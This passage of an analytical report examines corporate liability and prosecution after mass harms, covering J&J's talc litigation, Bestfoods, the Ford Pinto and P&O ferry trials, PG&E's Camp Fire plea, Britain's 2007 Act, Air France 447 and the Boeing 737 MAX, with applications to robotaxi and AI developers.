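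The federal plaintiffs then had difficulty proving causation. To win, a woman must show, through expert testimony, that talc probably caused her own cancer, not only that it can cause cancer. In two test cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers withdrew their experts after a hearing on whether the experts' methods were reliable. On 22 July 2026, the court ordered the plaintiffs to show why it should not dismiss the remaining claims.

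Five days later, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion settlement covering about 76,000 claims, or roughly $72,000 per claim on average. The settlement takes effect only if at least 95% of the claims join, and the company would pay no more than $3 billion of it in 2027. Johnson & Johnson (2026) still called the deal "proposed" in its third-quarter results. The company had already settled most of the claims over mesothelioma, a cancer closely linked to asbestos, but others have gone to trial. In one trial, a Massachusetts jury awarded a talc user $1.9 million, according to Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*.

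The $5.5 billion is much less than the $9 billion in the Red River plan, but claimants would not necessarily have done better in bankruptcy, because the Red River money would have arrived over many years and the causation ruling had weakened their bargaining position by the time of the final deal. Bankruptcy did not get Johnson & Johnson out of paying, but the two LTL cases kept most talc trials on hold from October 2021 until the summer of 2023. Delay like this means that some sick claimants will die before they are paid, and it saves the defendant money. At 5% interest, a company that can put off a $1 billion payment for five years needs to set aside only about $780 million today. A company that expects to delay payment therefore has a little less reason to spend money on safety.

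### When a parent is liable for its own conduct

Victims can avoid limited liability by showing that the parent itself did something wrong. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1998. A chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, had badly polluted the soil and groundwater. From 1965 to 1972 the plant belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods. The cleanup would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the federal government wanted CPC to help pay for it under a law that makes the "operator" of a polluting site liable.

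The justices unanimously held that CPC could be liable in two ways. A court could pierce the veil between CPC and its subsidiary, which requires the kind of abuse that Walkovszky's lawyers had to allege. Or it could find that CPC had operated the plant itself, which meant managing or directing the plant's work on pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about obeying environmental rules, and not just controlling the subsidiary. A parent may watch a subsidiary's results, approve its budgets and set general policies without becoming liable, because owners normally do these things.

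Many directors and managers work for both a parent and its subsidiary. The Court said judges should presume that these people are acting for the subsidiary when they make decisions about its business. But one CPC manager, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a prominent part in handling the plant's environmental problems. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to look more closely at this manager's role.

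*Bestfoods* concerned a single pollution statute, but courts apply similar reasoning to injuries. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire argued that the refinery was unsafe because the parent company had forced its subsidiary to cut its budget. Illinois's highest court held that a parent can be liable for foreseeable injuries if it specifically directs a budget strategy in disregard of the subsidiary's interests, but not merely for setting an ordinary budget.

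These rules can discourage a parent company from helping a subsidiary with safety. A parent that sends its best engineers to fix a dangerous plant may be liable if they make a mistake, but it will probably avoid liability if it leaves the plant to a badly staffed subsidiary.

### What happened to pollution after *Bestfoods*

The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel used the *Bestfoods* ruling to test whether protecting parent companies changes how subsidiaries behave. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution. Some could hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while others already required something close to veil-piercing. *Bestfoods* therefore gave parents much more protection in the first group's regions and changed little in the second's.

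In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions that subsidiaries' plants in the two groups reported to the federal Environmental Protection Agency before and after the ruling. Emissions rose 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. These plants seemed to be investing less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, rather than producing more. The effect also varied with how close a subsidiary was to insolvency, which is consistent with Shavell's model.

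The country has only a few appeals court regions, so some other regional change around 1998 might explain part of the difference. Plants also report their own emissions. But the result is consistent with Boomhower's finding in Texas, where the opposite change had the opposite effect. The increase in emissions was modest, perhaps because plants also had regulators, neighbours and their own assets to worry about.

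### Who owns the robotaxis

Several developers of autonomous systems belong to much richer companies. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, although outside investors hold some of Waymo's shares. Amazon owns Zoox, another robotaxi company. Tesla has no parent and runs its robotaxi business itself, so a victim could seek compensation from the whole carmaker's assets.

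The large AI developers also differ in ownership. Google DeepMind is part of Google. A nonprofit foundation controls the company that runs OpenAI's business. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%. Anthropic has no parent, but Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in it. Limited liability protects all these investors, though a firm that sells an AI model to its own customers could be sued for what it does as a seller.

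Waymo's parent hardly matters in an ordinary crash, because Waymo can pay. But suppose a faulty update causes hundreds of crashes in one day, and a robotaxi subsidiary with $8 billion owes victims $20 billion. The parent would lose its investment but would not owe the other $12 billion. Victims would probably fail to pierce the corporate veil if the subsidiary had kept proper accounts and started with a reasonable amount of capital. They would have a better chance if they could show that the parent's own staff had approved the update, or had ordered the subsidiary to halve its safety team to meet a launch date. The evidence would be in the parent's emails, and an executive who worked for both companies could claim to have made the decision for the subsidiary.

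No AI or robotaxi developer is known to have tried a Texas two-step. A rich developer would face the same dilemma over funding as Johnson & Johnson, and could not use the special provision for asbestos cases to protect its parent. A ruined developer would not need the manoeuvre, because it could file for bankruptcy in the ordinary way and its financial distress would satisfy the Third Circuit's test. Its victims would then share its remaining assets and insurance, and would have to prove a separate case against the parent to get anything more.

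## Companies tried for killing: Ford, P&amp;O and PG&amp;E

A bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits for damages but does not stop a criminal prosecution. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies electricity to much of northern California, was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy in 2020 when it pleaded guilty to killing 84 people. Prosecutors rarely secure such a conviction against a large company. They failed against Ford in 1980 and against the British ferry company P&O in 1990, for different reasons.

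### The Pinto trial

On 10 August 1978, a van ran into the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on a highway in Elkhart County, Indiana. The Pinto burst into flames, killing three teenagers: the sisters Judy and Lynn Ulrich and their cousin Donna. Becker, Jipson and Bruce recount in *The Pinto Legacy* that the van's driver had reached down for a cigarette just before the crash, and that the road had high kerbs and nowhere to pull over. Michael Cosentino, the county prosecutor, blamed the car. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision could push it onto sharp bolts.

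A grand jury charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide. It accused the company, acting through its employees, of recklessly designing and building a car that was likely to burn when hit from behind. Prosecutors had charged companies with crimes before, but never over the design of a product, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Prosecutor in Ford Pinto case dies*.

The law behind the charge was newer than the car, dating from 1977 according to WRTV's *1980*. The US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted, which is probably why the judge, Harold Staffeldt, narrowed the case. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), he ruled that the jury could find Ford reckless only for moving too slowly on a recall in the 41 days before the crash.

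Staffeldt also kept out much of the evidence. Cosentino wanted to show the jury Ford's crash tests, but Ford had run them on Pintos built before 1973, and Staffeldt ruled that the 1973 design was too different. He later refused other documents that Cosentino considered crucial. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*, Staffeldt said in open court that he had perhaps already admitted too much evidence and that a higher court might overturn a conviction because of it.

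Ford reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence, while Cosentino had a budget of $20,000, according to news reports collected in *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025). Ford's lawyers argued that the Pinto was an ordinary small car. A former head of the federal road safety agency agreed, and well over 90% of American cars had the fuel tank in the same place.

Ford's side also argued that no design would have saved the three teenagers. Cosentino's witnesses said that both vehicles were moving and that the van was going only 15 to 35 miles per hour faster than the Pinto. Ford said the Pinto was standing still and put the difference at more than 55 miles per hour. One of its experts testified that no small car of the time could have taken a 50-mile-per-hour impact without leaking fuel. A hospital orderly supported Ford's account, testifying that Judy Ulrich told him before she died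 that she had gone back for a fuel cap that fell off the car and was stopped when the van hit her.

The jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal, then cleared Ford unanimously on 13 March 1980. Some said afterwards that they thought the car was unsafe but there wasn't enough evidence to convict. According to the foreman, a few felt "a little shortchanged" by how little evidence the judge had let them see. A conviction would have brought a fine of at most $30,000, about a thirtieth of what Ford reportedly spent on its lawyers. Ford was probably more worried that the many other Pinto victims suing it could use a conviction in their own cases.

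### What a civil jury did with the same car

One of those victims, Richard Grimshaw, had already won a suit against Ford. He was 13 and riding in a 1972 Pinto when it stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at about 28 to 37 miles per hour. He survived with terrible burns, and the driver, Lilly Gray, died. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the jury learned that the Pinto's tank had failed at 21 miles per hour in Ford's tests. It also learned that a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 per car and made the tank safe in a collision much like Grimshaw's. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who testified at both trials, said that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap remedies, and went ahead to save money.

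The jury awarded Grimshaw, the passenger who survived, about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that figure. The family of Gray, the driver who died, received $559,680 and no punitive damages, because California did not allow them in a claim for wrongful death.

Ford complained that even the reduced award was much larger than any fine it could face for selling a defective car. The maximum federal fine was $800,000 for a related series of offences. The appeal judges replied that punitive damages had to be large because fines of that size would not deter a company that sells cars by the million.

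Ford eventually sold about 3 million Pintos, according to Birsch in *Ford Pinto Case*. Changing all of them at $15.30 each would have cost roughly $46 million. The $30,000 fine is trivial by comparison, and even the $3.5 million award is less than a tenth of that amount and less than a day and a half of Ford's 1976 profits. Only the jury's original $125 million award exceeds what Ford saved. Ford also had to settle other lawsuits and lost sales because of the publicity, so leaving the tank alone cost it much more than one award. But civil damages are not reliably large either. *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* reports that a civil suit over the Indiana crash produced just $7,500 for each plaintiff.

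The law professor Richard Epstein, in *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, argued that the Indiana prosecution should never have happened. Civil law expects a manufacturer to weigh the cost of a safety feature against the harm it would prevent. For example, fitting a $10 part to each of 20 million cars would cost $200 million. If the part would prevent 180 deaths and 180 injuries, a company is right under the civil rules to leave it out when those harms are valued at less than $200 million. Epstein thought it wrong for the state to invite this calculation in civil court and treat it as proof of recklessness in criminal court. He would have convicted Ford only if its officials had believed the car unreasonably dangerous when they sold it. For other cases he preferred civil fines for breaking specific safety rules.

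Epstein is right that the calculation should not be the crime. If it were, companies would stop writing such calculations down, and some would stop making them. But his test would still allow some prosecutions, and the California evidence came close to meeting it. Copp testified that two senior engineers had told him they were worried about the fuel system and that management would not change it if the change cost money. Denny Gioia, who ran Ford's recall office in the early 1970s, told Corporate Crime Reporter that both the prosecution and the acquittal were justified. His office usually wanted 25 to 50 reports of a fault before recommending a recall, and his file on Pinto fires never held that many.

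A company that makes driverless vans could use both of Ford's arguments. It too has to decide how much safety is enough, and it may change its software every few weeks. If a prosecutor offers test results from March to prove what the company knew before a death in June, the company can reply that the van was running different software by June.

### The ferry with no guilty director

In Britain, the obstacle to prosecution was that a company could be too large for a court to find it had a state of mind, which was not why Cosentino lost against Ford. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked the doors, and the bridge had no light to show the captain whether they were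 shut.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, blamed three members of the crew and the managers above them. In a passage quoted by Francis Kean, he said the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He also found that its directors had never asked what orders they should give for the safety of their ships. After an inquest jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed, prosecutors charged the company, by then part of P&O, and seven people, from the assistant bosun up to directors, with manslaughter.

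P&O argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, rejected this, and Douglas, in *Master or Servant*, treats the ruling as establishing that a company can be convicted of the crime. But in October 1990 Turner told the jury there was too little evidence to convict P&O or five of the seven individual defendants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two.

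The case against P&O failed because, under the old English rule, a company could be convicted of manslaughter only if someone who counted as its directing mind was personally guilty of it. The men closest to the doors were too junior to count. The directors were senior enough, but each had done too little, or was too far from the ship, for the evidence to prove manslaughter. Prosecutors could not combine several people's failures to convict the company. The rule therefore gave directors of a big company some protection if they knew little about safety.

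A small company had no such protection. In 1993 four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The Law Gazette reports that former employees of the activity centre had warned its managing director, Peter Kite, about the risks in a letter, and that he had not taken them seriously. Because Kite was plainly the company's directing mind, the jury could convict both him and the company. He served 14 months in prison, according to Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter*.

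The Attorney General later asked the Court of Appeal whether a company could be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence without proof that an identified person was guilty too. In its 2000 judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, the court answered no, leaving any change to Parliament.

### Britain's 2007 Act

Parliament replaced the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. ("Corporate homicide" is the Scottish name for the offence.) Prosecutors now have to prove that the organisation owed the victim a duty of care, and that the way it managed or organised its activities caused the death and was a "gross" breach of that duty, meaning that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. According to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007), a conviction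 no longer depends on the guilt of any individual.

The ferry case would have been much stronger under this test. A jury could have considered the sleeping crewman, the missing light and the board's lack of interest in safety together, as evidence that the business was badly organised.

But prosecutors also have to show that the way senior management ran the company was a substantial element of the breach. The Law Commission had proposed an offence without this condition, so the seniority of the people at fault would not have mattered. Parliament added the condition while debating the bill, according to the law firm Michelmores' *Corporate manslaughter*. This restores some of the advantage large companies used to have, because their senior managers can more easily say that they left the dangerous work to others. If those managers never set up a way to hear about problems, though, a prosecutor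 can argue that this was the failure.

The punishment is a fine with no upper limit. For the most serious cases involving organisations with a turnover above £50 million, the sentencing guidelines suggest £4.8 million to £20 million. A judge can also order the organisation to correct the failing and publicise its conviction. Only an organisation can commit the offence, but prosecutors can charge a director separately with manslaughter or a health and safety crime.

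vLex's *Corporate Manslaughter* records that Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a small company, was the first to be convicted under the Act, in February 2011, and that it lost its appeal. One of its geologists had died when a trial pit collapsed on him, and the judge fined the company £385,000. Courts convicted about two dozen organisations in the Act's first ten years, nearly all of them small or medium-sized. That is a clear increase from the six corporate manslaughter prosecutions Kean had counted before the reform, but a poor result for a law that Parliament passed largely because large companies were escaping conviction.

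In practice, the case against a smaller company may still be much the same as the case against its directors. Lion Steel, a manufacturer, pleaded guilty in 2012 after a worker fell through a factory roof. In *Sentence remarks R v Lion Steel*, the judge, Gilbart, observed that the prosecution's case against the company was effectively the one it had run against three directors. The company paid a £480,000 fine, and none of the three directors was convicted.

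Britain's 2026 rule on senior managers would probably change little in a case like the ferry disaster, even though it covers every offence. The 2007 Act abolished manslaughter by gross negligence for companies, and the 2026 rule still requires a guilty manager, which the 2007 Act does not. The new rule could matter more when a machine injures someone without killing them, or when a senior manager lies to those investigating a death.

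### PG&E pleads guilty 84 times

Prosecutors easily convicted PG&E, but the law limited the penalty. On 8 November 2018 a worn-out PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise and nearly 14,000 homes in and around it. It is still California's deadliest wildfire. Prosecutors charged PG&E over 84 of the deaths.

PG&E agreed in March 2020 to plead guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. That June its chief executive, Bill Johnson, stood in a courtroom and pleaded guilty on the company's behalf to each death as the judge read out the victims' names. Two days later the judge imposed a fine of about $3.5 million. KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire* reports that this was the maximum. California sets a fixed maximum fine for each count, and the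 limit does not rise with the size of the company, so the total came to about $41,000 per count. (French law also caps a company's fine for manslaughter.)

PG&E also paid $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation and agreed to spend $15 million on water for residents who had lost their supply (Lieff Cabraser, *PG&E Will Plead Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter Over Deaths*, 2020). In return, prosecutors agreed not to bring further charges, which disappointed some of the groups that monitor the company (Los Angeles Times, *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over Camp fire*, 2020), and nobody went to prison.

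The civil claims nearly ruined PG&E, which filed for bankruptcy because of them in January 2019. Its bankruptcy plan created a trust for victims of the Camp Fire and several other fires. Electricity Forum's *PG&E pleads guilty to 85 counts in 2018 Camp Fire* gives the trust's value as $13.5 billion. That is almost 4,000 times the fine. About half of the trust was PG&E shares, so the value of the victims' compensation depended on how well the company did afterwards.

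### Does punishing a company add anything?

If the aim is only to make carelessness expensive, the PG&E figures suggest that prosecution is hardly worth the trouble. Legislatures could raise the limit on fines (Britain has none), but courts could also award larger damages, which would go to the victims. Fines have the small advantage that a company can rarely insure against them, but they come out of the same assets as damages. Shavell's company with $20 million has no more to lose if it is prosecuted as well as sued, and every dollar it pays in fines may be one that its victims do not get. The case for prosecuting companies therefore depends mostly on what a criminal court can do besides taking money.

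A conviction publicly condemns the company. A business can treat damages as another cost, and it usually settles without admitting anything. Johnson had to plead guilty for PG&E to 84 separate deaths in front of the victims' families. Oh expects this kind of censure, together with fines, to be an adequate deterrent for manufacturers of driverless vehicles. Epstein saw the moral taint as a danger because an honest design mistake does not deserve it.

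How long such condemnation lasts is unclear. About 17 years after the Pinto trial, Becker and colleagues surveyed people who had lived in Elkhart County at the time. Only 11 completed the survey, and 38 others declined because they could not remember the case in any detail. Four of the 11 wrongly thought that Ford had lost. The sample is far too small to measure public opinion, but it raises the possibility that people remember the accusation better than the verdict. If so, much of the damage to a company's name comes from the trial itself. Lawyers remembered the case for longer. In *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002), the same researchers interviewed 22 participants and experts and concluded that the trial had influenced the development of corporate liability despite the acquittal.

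Prosecutors can also investigate without waiting for a victim who can afford to sue. They can obtain search warrants, call witnesses before a grand jury and continue a case when a family wants to settle. But this advantage depends on funding. Grimshaw's lawyers put far more of Ford's records in front of a jury than Cosentino did with his $20,000. The appeal judges in California saw punitive damages partly as a way of paying private lawyers to do such work.

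After a conviction in the United States, a judge can put a company on probation and supervise its conduct for several years. PG&E was already on federal probation when the Camp Fire started, because a jury had convicted it of safety crimes after one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. In 1997, another jury had found it guilty over a wildfire. When the probation ended in 2022, the supervising judge said that the attempt to rehabilitate PG&E had failed. Things might have been worse without supervision, but the record suggests that conviction alone does not make a company careful.

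Debarment, or exclusion from government contracts or a licensed trade, can hurt a company much more than a fine. If the company sells mainly to governments, debarment could end the business. It is less useful against a company that the public cannot do without, such as PG&E, which delivers electricity. It can also do more damage than intended. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after its conviction in 2002 for obstructing an investigation, and tens of thousands of its employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm could not be saved.

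Most of those employees had nothing to do with the crime, but ordinary fines also fall on people who had no part in it. A company pays with money that would otherwise have gone to its shareholders, or perhaps into wages, maintenance or lower prices. The Supreme Court answered in 1909 that the company had kept the profit from the crime. That makes the fine fair to people who held shares at the time, but many who bear it may have bought theirs years later. Still, limited liability caps their losses, and civil damages fall on the same people. If it is acceptable to take $13.5 billion from shareholders to compensate victims, a further $3.5 million in fines does not look like a serious injustice.

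The complaint that managers go free is stronger. An executive who expects to retire before the accident may care little about a fine on the company but might care a great deal about the prospect of prison. Epstein pointed out that Ford could be guilty only through its officers and engineers, yet Cosentino had charged none of them. Epstein took this as a sign that the case against Ford was weak, though it could also be a reason to charge the managers as well.

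That is easier to do in a firm the size of Kite's than in one the size of P&O. Prosecutors in the ferry case charged individuals, including directors, but convicted nobody. When several people share the blame, the evidence tends to be clearest against the person nearest the accident, who may have had the least power to prevent it. Charging the company avoids making a scapegoat of that person, but a manager who decided to save money on safety may then go unpunished.

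## Two crashes involving automated flight systems: Airbus convicted, Boeing not tried

How well pilots cope when an automated system fails depends partly on what the manufacturer and the airline have taught them. An airliner flies itself for most of a long journey, and when a sensor fails, the pilots can have only seconds to take over. Investigators often find that the pilots made mistakes, and pilots are easy to blame because they are closest to the accident and usually die in it.

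The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, killed 228 people, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346. In all three, the aircraft's automated systems received faulty sensor readings. A French court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and fined them €225,000 each. American prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving a regulator, negotiated payments of billions of dollars and dropped the case before trial.

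### How Flight 447 crashed

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. If ice blocks a probe, the speed reading can be badly wrong. The Airbus A330 has three probes so that its computers can compare the readings. This protects the plane when one probe fails, but not when ice blocks several at once.

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. Less than four hours after take-off, with the plane at 35,000 feet, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. A few minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the co-pilots took the controls. The flight computers also switched to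 a mode without their usual protection against raising the nose too far.

The engines were working normally, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The crew could have held the nose and engine power steady until the readings came back. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the co-pilot mostly kept it raised. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

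A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning's design can't have helped. It relied on a sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, and the computers discarded that measurement whenever the speed reading fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When a co-pilot briefly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so the right action seemed to set it off.

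The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings. It listed the pilots' mistakes and the reasons for them. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speeds, and no display clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators had also failed to notice that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly not followed the procedure for lost speed readings.

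### Seventeen years of argument over causation

Airbus and Air France knew before the crash that ice could block the speed probes. They had already decided to replace the type fitted to Flight 447, and Air France's first modified plane was ready on 30 May 2009, the day before the flight left Rio. The criminal case was about whether the two companies had acted too slowly and told pilots too little, and whether that had caused the deaths.

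Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019. After families and pilots' unions appealed, a higher court sent Airbus and Air France to trial, and in April 2023 the trial court acquitted both. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), Judge Sylvie Daunis found four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France. She found, for example, that Airbus should have had the probes replaced sooner and should have seen the pattern in incident reports from different airlines. But she held that "a probable causal link" was not enough for a crime.

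Suppose experts thought there was a 70% chance that better training would have saved the plane. In an English or American civil court, that would normally be enough for the families to win. But the remaining 30% chance that this crew would have crashed anyway is a lot of doubt for a criminal conviction. Daunis did hold the companies responsible in civil law, and a lawyer for the families complained that they had heard the word "responsible" but not "guilty".

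The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at that trial. They appealed anyway, saying they wanted the appeals procedure to run its full course, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The appeal was a completely new trial that lasted eight weeks in the autumn of 2025, and this time the prosecutors asked for convictions.

They got them on 21 May 2026. The Cour d’appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), listed four faults by Airbus:

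- It had not programmed the cockpit screen to explain the failure to pilots in the first few seconds, although earlier incidents had shown the need.
- It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had rated the loss of speed readings as "major" instead of "dangerous". A "dangerous" rating would have let the European regulator order better training and ground the aircraft.
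- It had been slow to warn airlines about ice at high altitude.

Air France had failed to train its pilots for the situation and made poor use of its own crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009. The court found that each of the six faults had contributed in an "indirect, but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. It rejected the argument that only the pilots had caused the crash.

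The appeal judges seem to have overcome the difficulty in the 2023 ruling partly by asking whether an untrained and uninformed crew was part of what went wrong, which is easier to be certain of than whether a warning message would have saved the plane. The finding still looks more convincing for the lack of training than for the missing message. Two pilots who did not react to a loud alarm for 54 seconds might not have reacted to another message on a screen, but practising stalls at high altitude teaches pilots to take that alarm seriously.

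Airbus can also point out that the European regulator reviewed the icing incidents before the crash, agreed with the "major" rating and decided not to require new probes. The appeal court still blamed Airbus for the rating. This seems fair if the regulator relied on Airbus's analysis, but harsh if it had the same facts as Airbus and reached its own view.

The conviction is not final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airbus noted in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. The court checks whether the lower court applied the law correctly, and can uphold the conviction, cancel it or order another trial, as the trade magazine Airways explains. It will not hear the evidence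 again. It does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Why the fine was €225,000

Under the French Penal Code, a company is guilty of an offence that one of its governing bodies or representatives commits on its behalf. These include the board, the chief executive and managers to whom they have delegated real authority. Prosecutors must therefore connect the offence to somebody fairly senior, as they did under the old English rule. This is easier in France because ordinary carelessness is enough for involuntary manslaughter, while Britain's 2007 Act requires a gross breach.

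Since 2000, French law has also been stricter with companies than with people. A person who causes a death only indirectly is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a danger they must have known about. Simple negligence can be enough to convict a company in the same position. So a manager who was slow to pass on a warning might be innocent while the company is guilty. This probably helps explain why no executives stood trial over Flight 447. Their absence from the trial disappointed some of the Brazilian families, according to Airways.

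A person convicted of involuntary manslaughter faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to €45,000. The maximum fine for a company is five times that, or €225,000. The Cour d’appel de Paris (2026) fined each company the maximum and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings.

The maximum fine of €225,000 does not rise with the number of deaths or the size of the company. For 228 deaths, it comes to about €987 each. In *Paris appeals court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter*, Hepher (2026) puts it at a few minutes of either company's revenue. If the fine were the only consequence, an airline certain of a crash and a conviction would have no financial reason to spend more than €225,000 to prevent the crash. A few extra simulator sessions for every pilot on a large fleet would cost more than that.

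Four months later, a Paris court imposed the same fine on a much smaller company, the Spanish firm Swiftair. In July 2014 a plane that Swiftair had chartered to Air Algérie crashed in northern Mali on its way from Ouagadougou to Algiers, killing all 116 people on board, 54 of them French. The investigation found that ice had probably blocked pressure sensors in the engines, so the automatic throttle supplied too little power and the plane slowed until it stalled. On 28 September 2026 the court convicted Swiftair of manslaughter because its poor crew training had "certainly" contributed to the accident, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). Swiftair's lawyers had objected that a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. The fine came to about €1,940 per death, roughly twice the figure for Airbus, because about half as many people had died.

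French law allows larger penalties against companies for some other offences. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States, and more than half of it went to France. The penalty in French settlements of that kind can be up to 30% of a company's average annual turnover. Parliament could link the fine for manslaughter to turnover too.

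Many of the families had spent 17 years trying to get the companies convicted, and money was not their aim. But AP (2026) reports that Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and leads a Brazilian victims' association, was unsatisfied after the verdict.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was a new version of a plane that Boeing designed in the 1960s. It had larger engines than earlier versions, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the plane's angle to the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

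Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. It later extended the software to ordinary low speeds, including the minutes after take-off, and let it move the tail about four times as far. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed and read much too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for several seconds. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch.

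This happened to Lion Air Flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. They could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. But MCAS was not in their manual, so they had to work out what was wrong while struggling to keep the plane in the air. On 10 March 2019, a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

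The automation failed in opposite ways on the two types of aircraft. The Airbus computers compared several speed readings, found that they disagreed and handed control to pilots who were not ready for it. The Boeing software did not compare the two sensors and kept acting on a false reading while the pilots tried to counteract its commands.

### A charge of deceiving the regulator

Before an American airline can fly a new model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much extra training pilots need. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, because simulator training would take time and cost airlines money. The FAA officials responsible for training believed that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed turns. Prosecutors alleged that two of Boeing's technical pilots learned that it also worked in other conditions and did not tell the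 officials. The FAA then left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines left it out of their manuals and courses.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging an agreement to interfere with the FAA's work through deception. Prosecutors never charged Boeing with homicide. Doing so would probably have been difficult, because the deaths happened abroad on foreign airlines, and American homicide law has little reach there.

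The fraud charge was also much easier to prove. Prosecutors did not have to show that the deception killed anyone, so they avoided the question that occupied the French courts for so long. They also did not need to find a guilty director, because under the American rule from the 1909 railroad case, the intent of two technical pilots would have been enough to convict the company.

Causation still came up because an American law, the Crime Victims' Rights Act, gives victims the right to confer with prosecutors only if the crime "directly and proximately" harmed them. The Justice Department thought that the people on the two flights did not qualify, since the victim of the fraud was the FAA. In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that they did. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer,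 summarises the argument that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes.

That argument is stronger for the first crash than for the second. Boeing had sent airlines instructions after the Lion Air accident, and the Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. By then the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. Simulator training might have taught them to act sooner, but a second sensor would have been more reliable protection.

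### Paying to avoid a trial

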